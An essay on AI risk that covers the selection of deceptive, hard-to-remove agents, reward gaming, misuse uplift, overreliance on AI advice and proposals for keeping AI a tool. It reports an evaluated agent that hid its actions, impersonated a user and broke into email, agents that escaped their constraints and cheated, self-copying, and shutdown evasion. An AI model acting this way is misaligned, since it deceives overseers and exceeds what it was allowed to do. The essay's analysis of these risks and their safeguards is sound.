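Hendrycks expects competition to determine which kinds of agents spread. A company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. Over many generations, which may pass very quickly for software, agents that deceive people, gain influence and are hard to switch off would become common. Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", but the word describes only their behavior, just as lions that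 kill other males' cubs behave selfishly without intending to spread their genes.

Nothing in this depends on biology. The Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next, doesn't mention genes:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much the trait changes between a variant and its copies. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of changes between a variant and its copies, which for AI would include changes developers make by retraining a model.

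Suppose half of all assistants are hard to remove, and these spread 10% faster than the others. In one round, selection raises their share from 50% to 52.4%. If developers then find and fix 5% of the hard-to-remove copies, the share falls to 49.8%. If they do this every round, it settles at about 45%. To eliminate the trait, they would have to fix more than one in eleven of the hard-to-remove copies each round. So the outcome depends on how well people can detect the trait and whether they have a reason to remove it.

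### Breeding AI and letting it go feral

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people control this process. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they consider these a bare minimum. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, where breeders could select for docility. Developers can partly foresee what a change will do, and they choose obedient and helpful systems because customers want them. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes along separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

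*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, an early experiment with digital organisms, is an ecosystem inside a sealed computer. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved that nobody had designed.

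The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that searches for better programming agents, is harder to classify. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Agents that score well are more likely to become the parents of later versions. The search also improves the agents' ability to modify their own code. Müller and colleagues think such methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the test problems and therefore wrote the fitness function.

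Boudry seems right about this system, but a human-written fitness function can still go wrong in the same ways as a reward. If a variant cheats on the tests, the search will copy the cheating. Breeders can also miss a rare fault. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that testers of a complex system mostly have to judge it by its behaviour. A variant that does something catastrophic in one task out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without doing so (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

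Another disagreement is about who the breeders are. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify and copy it. Müller and colleagues warn that some users will select models for their ability to grab attention or carry out attacks. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by people with bad aims, and that many separate breeders produced today's dogs and crops. His answer helps explain where the harm comes from but doesn't reduce it. Breeding for what customers like can also cause harm. Heylighen describes people who became psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions.

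Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. For evolution to occur, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread. If this happened outside human control, attempts to delete the copies would favour those that were hardest to find. Boudry thinks this will probably happen at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping the defenders.

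### Training for high scores

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped to invent training from human feedback, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that neither ordinary people nor presidents could stop them. He put the chance at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

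Christiano's worry does not depend on evolution or a survival instinct. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, think the problem comes from training that rewards AI for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Hinton added that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and used a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. The challenge alone can explain all of this, so the example is good evidence that a short task can lead to deception, but weak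 evidence of a motive that would outlast the task.

A takeover would probably require AI systems to keep working towards something for much longer than one evaluation. They could do this to get high scores, if they concluded that the surest way was to control the scoring and the people in charge of it. They could also do it if training had given them some other lasting goal that happened to earn high scores. Christiano expects fixes for reward gaming and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Better graders may not be enough, partly because several different goals could earn the same reward, as with the cleaning robot, even if that reward is exactly right in every training situation.

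### Which ingredient matters for which danger

Autonomy in the strong sense requires lasting motives, almost by definition, but not a fitness function. Evolution is only one way to produce such motives, and reinforcement learning may be another. Many of the dangers can arise without lasting motives or a fitness function.

| Danger | What it requires | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| An agent evades a shutdown to finish a job | A task, and the ability to work out what would prevent it | Lasting motives and selection |
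| Assistants that flatter people or are hard to remove become common | Differences between versions, and people who copy the successful ones | Any motive in the AI |
| Software spreads by itself and survives attempts to delete it | Self-copying outside human control, with differences that later copies inherit | Any motive in the AI |
| An AI works towards the same end for months, across unrelated tasks | A goal that persists in its weights or its notes | A fitness function |

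Heylighen's argument is most relevant to the last danger, since a system without lasting motives would have no reason of its own to carry a project from one task to the next. This is also the danger with the least evidence. Szeider's agents ran for only ten cycles, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all had the same test to pass. A more informative experiment would be to give an agent many unrelated tasks over several months, with a memory it controls, and check whether it keeps returning to something that none of the tasks required.

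## What harm a tool without goals could do

If no AI ever developed a goal of its own and companies never let one act by itself, AI would answer questions, write plans and make forecasts, and people would carry out every action. Companies already sell agents, so this scenario is hypothetical, but it separates the dangers of agency from those of ability. No AI would evade a shutdown, or break into another company's systems as the July agents did. But people would still have goals and make mistakes.

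### Borrowed skill

The desire to do serious harm and the skill to do it rarely go together, but a capable tool can give the skill to someone who has the desire. Researchers call this gain in ability "uplift" and measure it by comparing what people achieve with AI to what they achieve with just the internet.

In one case from legitimate research, a model supplied expertise that its user lacked. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was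 not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack harmed nobody, because no product used HAWK and the larger keys remain impractical to attack. Anthropic also told the designers about a month before publishing.

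Mythos ran here as several agents that chose their own experiments in a closed computing environment, so, like the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, it was not a pure tool. Most vandals could not afford such work, but a government or a large criminal gang could. Still, someone outside the speciality found a result that specialists had missed in two years of review, and a user with worse intentions could have kept it secret.

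Biology is the field where misuse could kill the most people, and the evidence there is mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had at most half an hour per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't yet getting the most out of them.

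In real laboratory work, by contrast, AI did not clearly raise novices' success rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 who could use the leading models of the time completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real difference. The AI group got further through most of the work, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

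*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. This weakens the argument, which some people drew from the trial, that laboratory work depends on practical experience that no text can supply. Models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, so the trial is much better evidence about the models of 2025 than about today's.

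The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 range is well below fivefold, and the doubling is a judgement that nobody can test in advance. An attacker would also have to get materials and avoid attention, which the trial didn't measure. Even so, an outbreak can spread far from where it starts, so a small increase in its probability matters more than a large increase in most crimes.

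Propaganda looks much less dangerous on present evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. One report described how they posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. At least one event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found so far, which suggests that the others achieved little.

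The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that their social media comments got few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write articles that real outlets would publish. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

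OpenAI can only count the campaigns it catches, and the Russian operators made theirs easier to catch by entering their paperwork into ChatGPT. More careful operators may have had more success. But even when text is easy to generate, a false story still has to compete with everything else people read. A catastrophe would probably require something else to go wrong at the same time, such as a military crisis in which leaders have no time to check a forged document.

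### Advice that nobody checks

A user with good intentions can still do harm by following a wrong answer. With Karnofsky's tool, the user has to notice bad recommendations, and people are worse at this than he might have hoped.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, some participants gained money for right answers and lost money for wrong ones.

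| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Money made people consult the AI less often, but most of the effect remained. Results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. In an experiment that asked people to rate their confidence, the average rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, although their answers were worse.

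These questions were a trap, and following a tool that is usually right makes sense. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, allow a fairer comparison, because their assistant gave right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. People working alone got 45.8% of a set of reasoning problems right. With the assistant available, they got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the assistant is right a fraction *a* of the time, the expected score is

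71.0a + 31.5(1 − a)

This is higher than 45.8 whenever *a* is above 0.36, so even an assistant that was wrong half the time would leave people better off on average if they followed it as readily as they did in the experiment.

An average counts all mistakes equally, though some do more harm than others. Someone who admits to not knowing a drug's correct dose will probably look it up, while someone who is confident and wrong may give the wrong dose. Professional training only partly protects people from trusting wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experimenters had first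 shown ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so error rates in a real clinic could be quite different.

Careful checking can also take longer than producing the answer. Besides the attack on HAWK, Mythos found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model took a week to find it, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Few users would spend a month checking. A reasonable test would miss some faults. The GPT-4.1 model trained on stories about vengeful advisers gave harmful advice only to rude users, so a polite tester would have found nothing wrong.

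Bad advice to one person is rarely a catastrophe, but millions of people now use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each choose a treatment, with a 1% chance of choosing wrongly. If doctors decide independently, about ten hospitals make the mistake. If every hospital follows the same model, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 make the mistake and a 99% chance that none do. Doctors would notice if patients everywhere started getting worse, and could change the treatment. The danger is greatest when the first mistake can't be undone, as with a false warning of a nuclear attack.

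### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction can change the world when people act on it, even if training never rewarded the model for that. Route advice is a familiar example. Suppose 1,000 drivers want to reach the same town by one of two roads, and the travel times in minutes are

motorway = 20 + cars/50
village road = 25 + cars/20

At first everyone drives on the motorway, which takes 40 minutes, while the empty village road would take 25. An app correctly reports this, and all the drivers switch. The village road now takes 75 minutes, while the motorway would take 20.

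The app could take its own influence into account. If 214 drivers take the village road and 786 take the motorway, both routes take about 36 minutes and no driver would save time by switching. A forecast of 36 minutes for both roads therefore stays true after people hear it. But to produce this split through its recommendations, the app has to recommend different roads to different drivers. It then manages the traffic as well as predicting it, even though it has no goal of its own.

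Sometimes either of two opposite forecasts would prove accurate if published. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if its customers stay calm, and a 99.9% chance if a forecast of failure makes them withdraw their money. A published forecast of either 2% or 99.9% would be accurate. If developers trained the forecaster on how its published forecasts turned out, with the same logarithmic loss as a language model, the 2% forecast would have an average loss of 0.098 and the 99.9% forecast 0.008. Training would favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because its outcome is more certain.

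Next-token training on old text doesn't give a model an incentive to influence events through its forecasts, because its predictions can't change text that has already been written. Retraining on news that earlier forecasts influenced might create a weak incentive of this kind. Even without such retraining, people who publish a forecast could accidentally cause a panic.

It is hard to know how often AI forecasts have done this outside traffic. A large share of the people involved must see a forecast and believe it, but in practice rival forecasts disagree and people ignore many of them. Most failures would also be easy to survive, like a traffic jam. A more frightening possibility is two hostile governments that each trust their own forecasting tool. If one tool predicts an attack, its government may mobilise, and the other side's tool may then correctly predict a war. This is speculative,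 but it could happen even if neither tool had war as a goal or made a calculation error.

### Power for whoever owns the tool

If a tool does the work of many skilled people, its owner needs fewer of those people to agree. Barandiaran and Almendros argued that this removes an old check on rulers, which is people's ability to refuse orders. The effect begins before machines carry out any orders.

Suppose a government wants to read all the messages of 10 million people, who each send 50 a day. If an official can read 2,000 messages a day, the job requires 250,000 officials. If a language model reads everything instead and passes on one message in 100,000, 50 officials could handle the remaining 5,000 a day at 100 each. People still make every arrest, but the government no longer needs 250,000 willing readers, any of whom might have leaked the plan or ignored a neighbour's joke about the president.

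Some evidence suggests that security services want this sort of help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI took those reports as signs of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. The effort evidently already had plenty of staff, so the case is only slight evidence that AI makes repression easier.

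It also shows that the company running a model has some control over how others use it. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to refuse, examine a user's requests and publish what it found. No outsider has the same control over how the company uses its own models, or over a government that runs one on its own computers.

Competition may limit this danger, and Barak expected many actors with competing goals to have similar abilities. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders as long as people carry out every action, though this protection is weaker if the government can identify likely dissenters before they organise. A group that used a much better tool to take power might keep that power for a very long time, so the harm could be catastrophic even if nobody outside the country died. The risk depends more on who has access to the best models than on whether those models have goals.

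### Planning ability that a later agent could use

If companies spend years building excellent planning and forecasting tools before anyone builds an agent with goals, the first such agent could use those tools. It might then skip the early stage that people who worried about AI agents once expected, in which agents would plan badly, fail in small ways and give everyone time to learn. Some writers call this a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computers become powerful before anyone has the software to make full use of them.

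The tools might help the new agent more than they help people. Suppose that, on a rough scale, people plan at level 50 and the agent, by itself, at level 10. A tool at level 60 raises people by 10 points and the agent by 50. By the same reasoning, safety research that makes planning tools more reliable, without helping people to understand or control agents, might mostly benefit later agents. One proposed response is to develop agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that agents arrive while the planning tools available to them are still weak.

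Events after GPT-4 fit the argument only partly. AutoGPT could query one of the best models available at every step, yet it kept getting stuck, so there was a period of weak agents after all. Companies have since trained the same models to plan and act, which leaves less unused planning ability for a newcomer to exploit.

The argument would apply better to the world this section assumes. If everybody kept to tools for twenty years while the tools kept improving, the first person to connect one to an agent loop would create something far more capable than AutoGPT. People defending themselves would have the same tools, and the owners could watch for suspicious requests, but they couldn't monitor an agent that had obtained its own copy. This could end in the worst catastrophe considered here, but only if somebody builds the agent, so the tools' stored ability adds to a danger that comes from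 agents.

### Which threats need an agent

In this table, an agent need not have goals of its own.

| Threat | Does it need an agent? | What agency changes |
|---|---|---|
| An AI evades shutdown or takes power for its own ends | Yes | It makes the threat possible, and the AI also needs a goal that conflicts with people's wishes |
| An AI breaks into outside systems while doing a task | Yes | It makes the threat possible, even if the AI has no lasting goals |
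| A new agent uses planning ability built up in earlier tools | Yes | The tools are harmless in this respect until an agent can use them |
| People follow wrong advice, many of them at once | No | Little while people decide, but an agent may act before anyone can check |
| A forecast causes the panic or conflict it predicts | No | Little, unless software trades or mobilises on the forecast automatically |
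| Someone finds a secret flaw in a code or a computer system | No | Makes it worse, since agents can search for flaws and exploit them day and night |
| Someone uses AI to help cause an outbreak | No | Makes it worse, since agents can take over more of the planning, though laboratory work still needs hands or robots |
| A government or company spreads propaganda | No | Makes it worse, since agents can run many false identities with few staff |
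| A small group takes or keeps power with a tool that others lack | No | Makes it much worse, since agents can replace people who might have refused an order |

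## Can advanced AI be kept a tool?

If AI remained a tool, the threats that require an agent would disappear and several others would shrink. But competition pushes companies to build agents, and anyone can turn a language model into one with a little software. Anyone who proposes keeping AI a tool therefore has to explain what would stop people from building agents. The most technically detailed proposal would change how developers train the model, so that nothing rewards it for the effects of its answers.

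### A predictor with no stake in its answers

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Bengio now directs research on it at LawZero, a nonprofit. In LawZero's view, agency depends on a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways it can affect the world). LawZero hopes to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

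Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suspect that ordinary training gives models goals nobody specified. Next-token training teaches a model to imitate people, including their drives, and training on human ratings rewards answers for their effect on the rater. The Scientist AI would work differently:

1. Software relabels the training data. If a newspaper says that a bridge is safe, the record becomes "this newspaper wrote on 3 May that the bridge is safe", which is true whatever state the bridge is in. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
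2. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could account for the records. It must include the claim itself ("the bridge is safe"), and it can add others, such as "the newspaper relied on an old inspection".
3. The predictor learns how probable each statement is, given all the data. It gives more weight to explanations that make the observed records likely.
4. A user asks how likely it is that the bridge is safe. The predictor answers with a probability, either at once or after averaging over several explanations. A base model would instead estimate how a person would continue the text.
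5. Separate software decides whether to release the answer or act on it.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select it for what happens after people use its answers. They may not choose between two saved versions by comparing how well each did in use. They can add later events to the next version's training data, but only as ordinary observations.

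This removes the incentive that favoured the ruinous forecast in the bank example. The surrounding software would use a written rule to choose between the two self-fulfilling forecasts, and the rule would presumably favour the calm one. The system would still influence the bank's customers, but people could read and change the rule it followed.

### A guardrail for an agent's actions

LawZero also wants to use the predictor to check other companies' agents. Suppose an agent that manages a firm's servers is about to delete a folder of backups to free some space. A technician's note says that the folder has a copy at a second site. However, the disk at that site shows no increase in use on the night in question. The predictor weighs two explanations, with invented numbers:

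| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of such a note | Chance of such a disk reading | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy exists | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0855 | 84% |
| The technician wrote the note but never made the copy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0160 | 16% |

A system that took the note as fact would have put the chance of a missing copy at zero.

The guardrail then compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing:

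excess = ln(odds of harm if the agent acts) − ln(odds of harm if it doesn't)

If deleting the folder does serious harm only when no copy exists, the odds of harm are 0.0160/0.0855, or 0.187. Leaving the folder alone has, say, a 1% chance of letting the disk fill up and stop an important service, which gives odds of 0.0101. The excess is −1.68 + 4.60 = 2.92, which is above a threshold of 1, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the agent then opens the second site and finds the files, the chance of a missing copy might fall to 0.1%. The excess would then be −2.31, and the guardrail would allow the deletion.

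Measuring risk this way makes the guardrail strict about rare disasters. The same threshold would block an action that raised the probability of harm from one in a million to three in a million, but allow one that raised it from 30% to 50%. An operator worried about both kinds of increase would need a second limit.

The guardrail would also slow work down. If it wrongly blocked one in 100 harmless actions, it would interrupt about 63% of tasks with 100 actions, and someone would have to deal with each interruption. A more tolerant threshold would cause fewer interruptions but let more harmful actions through.

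### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

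Nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require the guardrail to be badly wrong, usually many times, with false "safe" verdicts that are consistent with each other. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards causing harm.

The argument about R is less convincing if a single fault can produce many wrong verdicts at once. Neural networks can have such faults. For example, training on insecure code made models malicious in unrelated conversations. That result may not apply to a predictor trained on relabelled data, because the insecure code contained the bad behaviour and relabelling is supposed to stop a predictor from adopting what it reads. Still, the experiments are a reason to measure C before relying on the bound.

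Bengio and colleagues also accept that some part of the network might contain beliefs that the Explainer's statements can't express. They reply that a hidden agent would either show up in the explanations or have to keep making errors, which training penalises. But if those errors affected only one question in 10,000, they might barely change the average loss.

So far the Scientist AI is mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling must achieve but give no finished algorithm, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no results. The one experimental study on LawZero's research page in November 2026 used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it to identify the sentence, which the models did,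 often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to tell training from use, which would make tests of any AI design harder to trust.

To check for consequence-invariance, an auditor would need the training code and a record of how the developers chose between versions. Testing the finished predictor wouldn't be enough, because a predictor trained to influence people could give the same test answers as one that wasn't.

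The design also doesn't prevent anyone from building an agent. Karnofsky's short program needed a line that predicts the outcome of each action, and a Scientist AI would make those predictions very well. A programmer could ask it which of 50 actions was most likely to make a company bankrupt, then have software carry out that action. Bengio and colleagues agree that their guarantees don't rule this out. They propose putting any goals in readable code outside the predictor and having the guardrail check each action. This works if the developer wants the guardrail, but someone who stole a copy of the weights could leave it out.

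LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions of the predictor, but the proof doesn't cover the safety of those extensions. The proposal is therefore better understood as a way to build agents with visible goals than as a way to avoid building them.

### A ban on combining three properties

A law could restrict what companies build with models without restricting how the models are designed. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

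The essay's website, *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre argues that nobody should build a system with all three until its developers can guarantee that it is secure. This rule would allow a self-driving car, which can only drive, and a chatbot that knows a great deal about everything but responds only when asked. In an interview covered by TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre said that today's systems largely "sit there until you ask them to do something". This no longer describes the leading products, some of which companies advertise as working for days. The rule would now require removing existing products from the market as well as preventing new ones.

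This restriction would make office agents much less useful, since their usefulness comes largely from combining the three properties. An agent that could only book trains would be legal, but a person would have to take over whenever the task changed. Research might suffer less. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed a lot of autonomy and mathematical ability, but perhaps not general knowledge of law, medicine and persuasion. It is uncertain whether developers can train a system that excels at mathematics without that knowledge, since today's best systems start from broad next-token training.

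Regulators would also have to decide how much autonomy is too much. When Anthropic replaced the user's approval with an automated check in Claude Code, the product became more autonomous even if the model stayed the same. An inspector who examined only the weights would have missed the change. If the law required user approval but users clicked "yes" 97% of the time, the product would still legally count as a tool even though it was close to an agent in practice.

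Computing power is much easier to measure than autonomy, and Aguirre proposes limiting how much of it developers may use to train and run their systems. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Such limits also address the objection about loops. People could still turn a permitted model into an agent, but the agent would be less capable because the limits would have kept the model weaker.

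A legal limit on the computing power used for training becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that needs eight times the limit today will fit within it in three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and would need other countries to do the same, but a country that expected its rivals to cheat would be reluctant to go first.

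### A narrower ban on full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues defend a less sweeping rule in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They define fully autonomous agents as those that can write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. After reviewing agent products and research, they concluded that the risks to people rise as users hand over more control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, but add that the balance of benefits and risks depends on the task and on what the people involved do.

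Under this definition, a programming agent that writes and runs code all day can still be semi-autonomous if it can't leave its own folder or reach the internet. Companies could therefore keep most of what they now sell, and would mainly lose tasks whose limits nobody can set in advance. A firm might have an agent test new software on a sealed computer, but not let it install any software it chose on the computers that serve customers.

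The objection about loops is weaker here because the rule applies to the whole system. A model on its own is not fully autonomous, but someone who adds an unconstrained loop to it has built the kind of system that Mitchell and colleagues oppose.

The proposed ban on developing fully autonomous systems works less well when a system's constraints fail. Nobody at OpenAI had set out to build such a system, but for several days the ExploitGym agents wrote and ran code well beyond the constraints they were given. The ban therefore needs a test of whether the constraints hold.

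Inspectors could run such a test by giving an agent an incentive to leave its sealed environment and watching whether it gets out. They could also hire security experts, or use other AI agents, to look for exits. Testing for escape is more practical than measuring autonomy in general. An escape would prove that the constraints are inadequate, but if an attempt fails, another attacker might still find a way out.

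### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft plans to keep building agents but to prioritize human control over them. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft will guide model development in 2027 and beyond. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if it can only finish by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

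If the agent that had to move a company's records by Friday followed the code, it would not secretly copy itself, and its chance of finishing would be 72% instead of 90%. Few customers would want the extra 18 percentage points if the agent had to copy itself secretly to get them, so in such cases this priority seems to reduce the agent's usefulness only slightly.

The harder part is teaching a model which obstacles it may get around. A model that gave up at every obstacle would follow the code perfectly but be useless. If a strike cancels the user's train, a good agent looks for a coach, but if the coach would exceed the user's spending limit, the agent should stop and report the problem.

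Testers could check whether an agent follows rules by giving it tasks that can't be done within them. An honest agent reports that it has failed, while the ExploitGym agents spent days on ways to cheat. But even if an agent broke no rules in 1,000 such tests, its true rate of violations could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If customers gave it a million impossible tasks a year, that rate would mean 3,000 violations. The agent may also behave better when it detects a test.

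Microsoft's policy accepts agents, so its rules are supposed to apply even when a model runs in a loop. Further training might undo this, since a company that rewarded the model only for finished tasks could teach it to ignore the rules. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. A business could therefore buy an agent from Microsoft's cloud service that nobody had trained on the code.

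### Enforcing tool use

If a government went further than any of these proposals and allowed advanced models only as tools, the rule would be easiest to enforce for models that run on their developer's computers. The developer could refuse to accept function definitions, and could look for the steadily growing requests typical of an agent loop.

A user could disguise the loop as a conversation. A short program can ask the model in ordinary prose for the next step, carry it out, and write back "I tried that, but the train is full." To the developer, the program would look like a customer following the model's advice.

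Limits on speed would be harder to evade, and they would constrain large teams of agents more than a single agent. If each account could send one request a minute, a single agent could still take 1,440 steps a day, which is enough for many office tasks. But the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, which a single account would need more than five years to send at one message per request. With 10,000 accounts it would take four and a half hours, so the developer would also have to verify who its customers were.

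None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then run the model on their own computers with no limits or logs. A law could punish people for the harm their agents do, but it would deter an anonymous criminal far less than a company with assets to lose. To prevent such agents, a government would have to restrict publishing the weights of the most capable models. This would also take powerful tools away from researchers and small firms, and leave more control with the few companies that hold the weights.

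Developers may be the hardest to police. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so restrictions on customers would have made no difference. Inspectors would need access to a company's internal records, including those on unreleased models.

### Which proposals also reduce misuse

All of these proposals could lower the risk from agents if people followed them. Their effect on misuse varies more, because someone who wants to cause an outbreak or find a secret flaw in a bank's software may need only good answers from an AI.

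LawZero acknowledges that its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. An honest predictor might even make misuse easier, since it would give accurate answers about dangerous experiments too. The guardrail could help by blocking those answers, because releasing an answer counts as an action. This would protect the public from ordinary users of a hosted model, but not from the operator, who sets the guardrail's threshold and decides which harms count.

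Aguirre's limits on computing power would probably reduce misuse the most, since a weaker general model gives everyone less help. They would be less effective against misuse of specialised tools for designing proteins or finding software flaws, which could be highly capable and still legal. Mitchell and colleagues' proposed rule would make it harder to run many agents for fraud or hacking, at least for people who obey it, but a chatbot could still advise a criminal on each step.

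Microsoft gives priority to human control, but that does little by itself to prevent misuse, because the person in control may have bad intentions. A model that always accepts correction is safer for a careful hospital to use, but it is also more useful to a government that wants to read its citizens' messages. Preventing such misuse requires refusals by the model, limits on access, or some other check on the people who give the orders.
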